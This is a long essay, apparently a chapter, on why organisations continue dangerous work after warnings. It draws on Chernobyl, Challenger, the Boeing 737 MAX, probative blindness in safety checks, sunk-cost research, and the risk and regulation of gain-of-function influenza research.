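Nobody can work out how dangerous it is to drift from safety standards without knowing how many programmes drifted and had no disaster, and accident inquiries do not provide that number. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 hazardous programmes have a disaster within a decade, and that inquiries find 9 of those 10 had drifted. If 600 of the other 990 had drifted too, the chance of disaster would be 1.5% for programmes that drifted and 0.26% for those that had not. Drift would make a disaster about six times as likely, but more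 than 98% of the programmes that drifted would still avoid one. If 891 of the 990 had drifted, the chance would be 1% either way, and drift would make no difference.

The objection is much weaker against the explanation of *Challenger*. The link between cold and damage comes from comparing shuttle flights with each other, including those with no damage, so it does not depend on how other organisations behave. Sedlar and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley, who tracked the anomalies that NASA reported throughout the shuttle programme. Before each of the two disasters, reports declined as successful missions accumulated. The researchers thought it more likely that engineers had stopped regarding some problems as anomalies than that they had been fixing them. Hamlin's reconstruction, in which the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, supports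 this interpretation for the years before *Challenger*.

NASA also had an example of similar damage that had proved harmless. The shuttle's boosters were based on those of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket, and gas had routinely broken through the putty in Titan's test motors as well. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of another shuttle contractor, wrote to Mulloy that Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. NASA cited Titan's history in its paperwork as a reason to keep the shuttle's joint. But Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough that it often kept the pressure off the ring altogether, while the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them.

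## Warnings that reach no one who will stop the work

George Morefield's letter about the booster joints reached Lawrence Mulloy, who could have held up a launch. Many warnings never reach anyone with that power. The people who find a fault may work in a different unit from the people it endangers, and may never have a reason to talk to them. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who need it, although nobody means to hide it. In other cases, people hide it deliberately. A warning can also go to a review that records it and closes the file, or to a regulator that depends on the organisation it oversees and is in a poor position to order a halt.

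A reporting hotline might help when a warning is stuck in one department, but it will not help when the regulator already has the warning and lets the work continue. The Chernobyl reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX illustrate the difference.

### The shutdown rods at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed reactor number 4. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations. The agency's advisers found this plausible, but they revised their view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, which puts much more weight on the reactor's design. It includes a 1991 report in which a Soviet commission traced warnings about the design back to 1975.

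The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which water flows through tubes in a large block of graphite and boils as it carries off the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, and with well-used fuel this can raise the power, which makes more steam. The designers had calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its cooling water, but calculations in 1980 and 1985 showed that the reaction would run out of control.

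Operators stopped the reaction by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber reached it. If operators had pulled nearly all the rods up, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a surge of power.

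### Who knew about the fault

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. But the ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a commission to examine how steam affected the reaction and whether the shutdown system was adequate. Its resolution of May 1976 records the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, that the RBMK needed an additional, faster shutdown system. Nobody installed one until after the Chernobyl disaster.

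A different ministry ran the power stations, and according to the Soviet commission, the people in charge of operating RBMKs never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The information could have helped them, because the Leningrad operators had let the absorber in the core fall well below the equivalent of 15 rods before the accident, and the Chernobyl operators did the same a decade later.

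Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl number 4. They proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely and redesigning the rods to remove the column of water. In a letter that December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would likely "reveal other dangerous situations."

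In February 1984, the institute that had designed the reactor told every RBMK plant and other organisations that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. Reactor 4 had 211 rods. The limit never entered the operating procedures, and the IAEA advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten." Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

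The plants did receive a warning of sorts about a future restriction, but nobody explained the danger to the operators. The restriction might not have been enough anyway, because it would have let them run the reactor with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, while the existing rules required them to shut down at 15.

The operators knew the rule about 15 rods, but they thought it was meant to help them keep the power even across the core and did not know that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods in the core was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer, and no alarm sounded if the number fell too low. Calculations after the accident showed that with the equivalent of seven rods in the core, the shutdown system would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

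### The fourth attempt at a test

The test that ended in the disaster was meant to make the reactor safer. Engineers wanted to know whether, if the plant lost its outside power supply, a turbine could generate enough electricity as it slowed down to keep the cooling pumps running. In 1982 they tried this on reactor 3, but the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. They tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Reactor 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a successful test, although its safety design relied on the turbine being able to power the pumps.

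The rules did not require plant managers to get approval for such a test from the reactor's designers or the regulator. Managers treated it as a test of electrical equipment, but it changed the power supply to the cooling pumps. From 1984 the test programme also included disconnecting the emergency cooling system. The people who wrote the programme did not understand how an RBMK would behave under the conditions they planned. The designers knew about the rods, but nobody had to show them the programme. This is structural secrecy, because each group could follow its own rules without anyone comparing the test plan with what the designers knew about the rods.

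During preparations for the fourth attempt, in April 1986, the reactor's power fell almost to zero, and the operators could raise it to only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the intended 700. By then they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. They went ahead with the test, and soon after it began, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The advisers think the power surge from the rods was probably decisive, although they say nobody may ever know for certain.

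The operators were at fault too. They had run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for hours the day before, and they changed the test conditions on the spot. INSAG-7 withdraws several of the original accusations but still calls their critical actions "most ill judged." Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, objected to parts of the revised account in Nuclear Engineering International, where he rejected the claim that high coolant flow had caused boiling to begin at the very bottom of the core. That dispute is about how the surge began and does not affect the evidence on who knew about the rods.

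The danger did not depend on unusual operators. The Soviet commission described how a reactor running normally at full power, with the equivalent of 26 rods in the core, could automatically reduce its power after a fault elsewhere. About an hour later, the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods could be left in the core, and trying to shut the reactor down might then have had the same result.

### Withheld or lost?

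Information about the Leningrad accident seems to have been withheld. The official explanation blamed one faulty part while the ministry's own commission was studying flaws in the design. The warning from Ignalina was not secret in the same way, since the designers wrote to every plant. But the warning in their letter never became a rule, apparently through neglect.

The Soviet commission assumed that the designers had never worked out how bad the consequences could be and did not realise that the flaws could lead to disaster. But they certainly knew what needed fixing. Less than six weeks after the accident, they announced technical changes that included keeping the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They did not tell the Vienna meeting about the rod effect that August, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it at a conference in 1987.

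A strong regulator might have forced the designers to act on any of these warnings. But until 1984, the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Even after the government separated them, the regulator belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and needed their electricity.

### Safety work that could not have found the problem

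Soviet rules required the safety report for a new plant to list every departure from the nuclear safety regulations, so that the regulator could decide whether to allow it. The report for reactors 3 and 4 at Chernobyl listed none, and three state bodies approved it between January and May 1975. The 1991 commission found that the design had broken nine articles of those regulations, several of them because of the rods and the slow shutdown system. Since there were officially no departures, nobody developed measures to compensate for them.

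The approvals made people more confident without telling them much about the reactor. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call this "probative blindness". They use the term for a specific piece of safety work that people expect to learn about safety from, but that doesn't change the organisation's beliefs and gives more confidence than is justified. People do the work, often conscientiously and at great expense, so it differs from skipping a check.

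One clear example is the lithium-ion battery of the Boeing 787. In 2006 the battery's maker drove a steel nail into one cell to cause a short circuit. From that single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. The maker also scanned every finished battery for defects, but investigators later found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show them. Another contractor used the conclusion about short circuits in its risk calculation. Boeing reviewed that calculation and the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's full analysis, but neither found the mistake. In January 2013, two batteries failed within nine days of each other, when the fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours.

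Passing such checks can be weak evidence that a design is sound. Suppose engineers think a design is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and a review passes every sound design and 95% of flawed ones. After a pass, the probability that the design is flawed should fall from 50% to about 49%. Passing five independent reviews would lower it to about 44%. If all five reviewers rely on the same nail test, their reviews are not independent, and the probability should fall by less.

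Other checks find the problem, but people explain the result away. In April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, and it rose again, which meant the cement was leaking. The crew decided the surrounding fluid was squeezing the pipe, repeated the test on a different pipe, and accepted the second result even though the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

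Something similar happened during *Columbia*'s last flight. Engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from the foam strike, and it predicted dangerous damage. They believed Crater tended to overestimate, so they judged the damage acceptable, though without much confidence. Their doubts faded as the result passed up to the mission's managers, who took it as confirmation that the foam was harmless. The weak analysis and structural secrecy made each other worse.

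Safety work can remove a warning that people already had. When the Australian government subsidised home insulation in 2009, industry representatives told officials about electrocutions in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops, but the resulting risk register left out installers' training and workplace safety. Four installers died, two of them by electrocution while fitting foil.

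Rae and Alexander found these cases by working backwards from four well-known failures, and they say that people can recognise the pattern only in hindsight. Their study therefore cannot show how much ordinary safety work is useless. People can still ask beforehand how likely a check would be to reveal the danger if it were real. Nobody seems to have asked this about the scanner that could not show the defects, although the answer would have been easy to find.

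### The 737 MAX between its crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set it off more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots repeatedly countered it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157.

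Boeing's own staff had warned it about MCAS long before the 737 MAX crashes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and its own safety assessment assumed that pilots would need only four seconds to respond.

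Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's managers wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. New features that needed explaining put that goal at risk.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could no longer claim that it had not been warned. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive warning MAX owners that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain." It told pilots to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. The directive did not mention MCAS, because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. A bulletin that Boeing had sent out the day before did not mention it either.

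The FAA later explained that the unfamiliar name MCAS might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to act rather than work out the cause. There is some sense in this, since pilots may have only seconds, but the name was unfamiliar because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the manual. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a faulty sensor produced quite different signs in the cockpit from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which slowed diagnosis. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

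In December 2018, the FAA estimated that if nobody changed MCAS, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, but the aircraft kept flying. The estimate works out to about one crash every three years from a single fault, in an industry where fatal crashes had become extremely rare. Good Morning America reported the figure after House Democrats made the analysis public a year later.

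The argument for letting the MAX fly was that nobody planned to leave MCAS unchanged for 45 years. Boeing was preparing new software, so only the risk over the next few months mattered, and pilots now had instructions for dealing with the fault. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over the 45 years, the chance of one in any four months would be about 10%, though lower in the early months because the fleet was still small. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, when the fleet was even smaller. If crashes had continued at that rate, the chance of another within four months would have been about 21%. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, but the MAX had no other crash record to use.

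The decision therefore depended heavily on pilots responding correctly. That November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and a trained pilot were both "part of the system", so a faulty sensor alone could not bring the aircraft down. The airlines' pilots had received no training on MCAS, and the only evidence Boeing had from its 2012 simulator test suggested that even an expert might react too slowly. NASA had made a similar mistake when it counted on a second O-ring that might not seal.

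In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air accident to two members of Congress as a "one off" and attributed it to poor performance by the pilots. Soviet officials had explained Chernobyl similarly. Blaming the crew makes it easier to carry on, because it suggests that the same machine would be safe with a better crew. Pilots' actions contribute to many accidents, so the explanation is often partly true. But in its own guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to consider whether crews could handle a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength."

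### Should developers certify their own work?

The FAA authorises some of an airliner manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing's employees did much of the MAX safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

The main defence of delegation is that only the people who build a machine have the expertise to assess it. To match Boeing's engineers, a regulator would need a large team of its own, which would still be learning from documents what Boeing's engineers had learned by doing the work. Barkett and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI companies, which assess their own models. Delegation also has a good record, since Boeing and the FAA had worked together for decades, mostly with success, while flying became very safe.

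The history of the MAX supports part of this defence, because Boeing's own staff did find the problems. Besides the test pilot in 2012, a Boeing employee authorised to work for the FAA asked colleagues in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty. An outside inspector might never have thought to ask this. An engineer replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day, another engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight the system and gradually lose the ability to keep the aircraft level, which is roughly what happened on the Lion Air flight.

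But all of this knowledge stayed inside Boeing. It took a simulator and an expert to find out that a pilot needed more than ten seconds, but an FAA engineer who saw the result could have asked, without either, why the safety assessment assumed four. Boeing also learned in August 2017 that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the light in 2020, and told the FAA and its customers only after the Lion Air crash. A developer's expertise is a good reason to let its engineers run the tests, but not to let the developer choose which results the regulator sees.

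The FAA also had more expertise than the defence suggests. In 2015 its specialists thought that several systems on the MAX would require simulator training, but the agency ultimately required none. MCAS was not one of those systems, but pilots trained in a simulator would at least have had a chance to encounter it. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Hiring more experts would not have helped much if managers kept overruling them.

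Delegation explains why the FAA certified the MAX without understanding MCAS. It explains less about the months after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA knew about the software, had its own estimate of future crashes and could have grounded the aircraft without anyone's permission. Grounding the MAX would have meant admitting that the agency had approved an unsafe aircraft less than two years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought that both Boeing and the FAA were more intent on justifying their earlier mistakes than on facing the danger. The committee's evidence cannot establish officials' motives, but a regulator that wrote all its own safety analyses would have the same reason to defend those analyses.

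## Sunk costs and risks that fall on others

People sometimes continue work they know to be dangerous. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying despite its own estimate of the danger. People may continue because they have put so much into the work that stopping feels like a waste, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. They may also expect other people to suffer most of the harm, which economists call an external cost.

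### Money that is already gone

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. It is the same whether a project continues or stops, so in principle it should not affect the choice. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. When the $1 million was the last of the budget for a project already 90% complete, 41 of 48 students (85%) chose to spend it. When the project had not started and the $1 million was for all of it, only 10 of 60 (17%) did.

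Students whose imaginary company had already spent the money also put the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41% on average compared with 34% among the other students. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimates led students to continue or whether students raised their estimates to justify continuing. If estimates of safety shift in the same way, someone who has given ten years to a hazardous programme may sincerely rate it as safer than a newcomer would.

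One weakness of the plane story is that the students who had spent the money also had a nearly finished plane, and some people like to finish things. Petroleum geologists who answered similar questions about drilling for oil became less willing to pay for another well as the number of dry wells grew. A dry well brings nobody closer to finishing, and geologists can learn something from it about the next one.

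Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money. They randomly assigned buyers of season tickets for a university theatre to pay the full price of $15 or to receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used about 3.3. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays or over the season as a whole. The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one, which is odd if the size of the sunk cost matters.

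Learning about sunk costs did not stop some students from letting them influence a decision. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had accidentally booked two ski trips for the same weekend, one costing $100 and the other costing $50 but likely to be more fun. About a third chose the $100 trip, even among those who had studied sunk costs in an economics course that semester.

In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students took part in a role-playing exercise in which they made an investment decision for a company. Staw varied whether they were personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had turned out well or badly. Students who felt responsible for a bad investment put more money into it than those whose choice had succeeded, perhaps because stopping would have meant admitting a mistake. This well-known finding is uncertain, since FORRT's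 *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two later attempts to reproduce it, one with mixed results and one that failed.

Researchers had proposed so many causes of escalation that *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to compare them. The size of the sunk-cost effect varies widely, from a gap of nearly 70 percentage points in the plane story to less than one extra ticket in six months at the theatre. Sunk costs are therefore a plausible explanation for persistence, but a weak one without direct evidence from the programme in question.

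A history of irregular success may make escalation worse. In *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, people invested in a stock that later only lost money. Only those who had earlier seen an irregular mix of losses and returns kept investing, much as Ferster and Skinner's pigeons kept pecking.

Sometimes finishing is the right choice. If the last £1 million will buy something worth £2 million, it makes sense to spend it, even if spending the first £9 million was foolish. People who want a project to survive can take advantage of this by spending quickly. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to start building plants before opponents noticed, and who said that by the time they challenged the licence, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground."

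McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on Commitment* that banks reduced escalating commitment to struggling business borrowers by monitoring individual lenders more closely and by changing who made the decision. But some lenders avoided this scrutiny by refusing to downgrade a struggling borrower, and then committed more to that borrower. Researchers may similarly avoid calling an experiment dangerous if doing so brings in outside reviewers.

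### Who gains and who pays

A laboratory can also have a good financial reason to continue even when nobody is making a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that its work is worth £5 million a year, of which the laboratory receives £4 million in grants, fees and prestige. Each year, a pathogen has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and doing £100 billion of damage. The laboratory could lose at most £200 million, which is all it owns.

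| | The laboratory | Society, including the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year | £4 million | £5 million |
| Cost of an escape | £200 million | £100 billion |
| Expected cost per year | £20,000 | £10 million |
| Result of continuing | Gains £3.98 million | Loses £5 million |
| Highest yearly risk worth taking | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20,000 |

If the true risk is anywhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, continuing is worthwhile for the laboratory but not for society. Better data would not end this conflict, because the two sides can agree on every figure in the table. Liability would not end it either, because a laboratory ordered to pay £100 billion would go bankrupt after the first £200 million. Rivals add to the pressure to continue, since a laboratory that stops may lose its share of the benefit to one that doesn't. The same problem appears in models of a race between AI companies.

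The table leaves out conscience, which matters to many researchers, and the danger to staff, who would probably be the first to fall ill. It also depends heavily on the £1 million of benefit to outsiders. If the research led to vaccines worth £20 million a year to outsiders, society would gain £14 million a year by continuing, and a laboratory that considered only its own £4 million might do too little of the research. Scientists who defend dangerous virus research argue that the benefits to outsiders are very large.

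### Bird flu in ferrets

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. The experiments became the best-known example of enhanced-pathogen research, often called gain-of-function research, which is expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

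The scientists argue that changes like those they study in the laboratory can also arise in nature, where nothing contains the virus. H5N1 circulates in birds, and each infected animal gives it another chance to adapt to mammals. Before 2011 some experts doubted that it could ever spread between mammals through the air. The ferret experiments showed that such a virus was possible, which gave governments a reason to prepare. If scientists know which changes in a virus matter, they can look for them in samples from farms and wild birds, and health officials can start work on a vaccine earlier. Laboratories can also test whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against a dangerous strain before one appears in nature. Safer experiments on part of a virus cannot show whether the whole virus would pass from one animal to another.

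Defenders also argue that stopping can do harm. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that specialists fear limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. During an earlier pause, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) warned that important work was more likely to go undone or move elsewhere the longer the pause lasted. If the work moved to a country with weaker rules, the pause could increase the danger.

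Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, strongly support research on deadly pathogens and think almost all of it can go ahead with little or no risk of starting an epidemic, but they object to creating new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War. They read it as allowing an experiment that endangers lives only if its benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them. They believe safer methods would do more for both surveillance and vaccines. If they are right, these experiments have to be justified by the benefits they add, rather than by the benefits of virology in general.

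### Two thousand deaths a year, or almost none

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on a transmissible flu virus has about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak, which they put at 5% to 60%.

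Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect roughly a quarter to two fifths of the world's population and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. By the corrected figures in their erratum (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015), it would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. The expected toll is then 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Almost all of that 800-fold range comes from uncertainty about how easily an outbreak would escape control and how deadly the virus would be.

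When Lipsitch presented the estimates at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." In a letter to the same journal in 2015, he argued that records from other laboratories were a poor guide to his own and that the real risk was far lower. His staff worked behind extra physical barriers, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and had antiviral drugs and isolation plans ready for an accident. And in his experiments, the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died.

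Fouchier's point about the infections has some merit, since none of the four involved a virus, but this is weak evidence of a lower risk. Even if all 2,000 laboratory-years had been spent on viruses without an infection, a risk of up to 0.15% a year would still be plausible by the rule of three, only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

The precautions make much more difference. If three of them each cut the risk of an outbreak to a tenth and worked independently, together they would cut it to a thousandth. An infection risk of 0.2% a year would then be equivalent to one of 1 in 500,000. But it is doubtful that they are independent. A worker who does not notice an exposure will neither take an antiviral drug nor go into isolation, so those two precautions can fail together. Nobody has observed enough accidents in such laboratories to measure how often that would happen.

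These inputs can decide whether the research is worth doing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a natural flu pandemic kills 10 million people every 40 years, an average of 250,000 a year, and that enhanced-pathogen research would prevent 1% of those deaths, or 2,500 a year. If ten laboratories did the work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate would imply 20,000 expected deaths a year from escapes. If precautions made the risk a thousand times smaller, the figure would be 20, far fewer than the lives saved. So two people who both accept the benefits in full, and accept that a pandemic could kill a billion people, can still disagree about the work if they estimate the chance of an escape differently.

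### Infections without a denominator

The record of ordinary laboratory accidents is long but incomplete. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, news reports and databases, and reports 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. It attributes 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. It also records 16 accidental escapes, although some never left the building. Because the count starts in 2000, it omits the smallpox that escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978. The following are five of the more serious escapes.

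| Escape | People known to be exposed | Known infections | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore, August 2003 | 84 | 1 | Procedural error |
| SARS, Taiwan, December 2003 | 74 | 1 | Procedural error |
| SARS, Beijing, April 2004 | 747 | 11 | Procedural error |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, August 2007 | Not stated | Virus reached nearby farms | Damaged drains |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Not stated | 10,528 | Expired disinfectant at a vaccine plant |

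None of this translates easily into a risk for enhanced flu viruses. Half of the 309 infections were with one common type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak among American students and laboratory employees. Teaching laboratories handle such bacteria with fewer precautions than high-containment laboratories take. Experience does not fully protect people, though. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, and most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years.

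The count also depends on how people search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, 276 of them in research laboratories. The total is more than twice the earlier count, and the three extra years are unlikely to explain the difference. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that no existing list of accidents is complete, partly because case reports rely on self-reporting. A laboratory worker who catches something already common in the community may never find out where it came from. Scientists also still disagree about whether COVID-19, the most important possible entry on any such list, began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals.

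Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate, because nobody knows how much work produced them. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the United States had 1,362 level-3 laboratories in 2008, but the worldwide number is unknown and probably several thousand. American records are better for "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins whose use the government controls. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 639 possible releases of select agents to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Eleven involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else.

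The United States had 10,639 workers approved to use select agents in 2010. If that number was typical of the seven years, about one approved worker in 6,800 became infected each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby used other records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which implied about one infection per 100 full-time worker-years. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 70. Much of the difference may come from the denominators, because the institute's figure is based on hours worked in the laboratory, while many approved workers may seldom handle a pathogen. Both sides can therefore calculate very different risks from real infections.

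Blacksell and colleagues list no escape of an enhanced pathogen, which offers some reassurance, but not much. If, say, ten laboratories had done such work for 15 years without an escape, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk of an escape at 2% a year per laboratory, which is 400 times the risk that society could accept in the earlier example.

A draft policy from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, may improve the count of incidents used to calculate incident rates. It would extend NIH's safety rules to naturally occurring pathogens and require institutions to report every incident at the two highest safety levels, including potential exposures (NIH, 2026). Calculating a rate also requires hours of work, which would still be missing unless NIH asked for those too.

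### Who decides when to stop

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that in January 2012 the lead researchers on the ferret studies and 37 colleagues agreed to the first halt, a voluntary one of 60 days. They would do no experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and none with strains that already spread between ferrets. They extended the halt and ended it after a year, although three of the leading researchers had acknowledged that some countries had not yet met the conditions for resuming. The researchers gave up a year of this work, which counts against the idea that they think only of their own interests. But they stood to gain from resuming, and they decided when to do so without a vote from the people who would suffer from an escape.

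The second came from a funder, the US health department, which in October 2014 paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS, MERS and similar viruses. Blacksell and colleagues list incidents at government laboratories that year, including a possible anthrax exposure at the CDC, a sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus at NIH. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes how the department lifted the pause in December 2017, after writing criteria for deciding which experiments to fund. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, wanted officials to publish their reviews before the experiments began, so that outsiders could see how they had weighed the risks.

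In 2024 the government combined its separate rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH then ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function" projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

The replacement policy took more than a year. Dated 20 July, it bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes (United States Government, 2026). These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of such work, reads the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and calls several of its provisions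 excellent in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

If research might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers must also stop immediately if their work turns out to meet the definition, and report it within 24 hours. This is a stopping rule, a condition for halting work that is set in advance. It shifts the burden of proof towards the laboratory and lets people who do not depend on the grant decide whether the work goes ahead.

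But researchers make the first judgement about their own proposals. Saying that an experiment might be dangerous leads to a risk assessment and about three months of outside review, so scientists are tempted to say that it is not, much as the bankers declined to downgrade their borrowers. Funding agencies are supposed to check. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the answers of "no danger" each year, and a researcher who gives a false one can lose five years of federal funding.

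The definition is a more immediate problem. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter rules for years, thought the policy's vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. If she is right, the public loses useful research as well as dangerous research.

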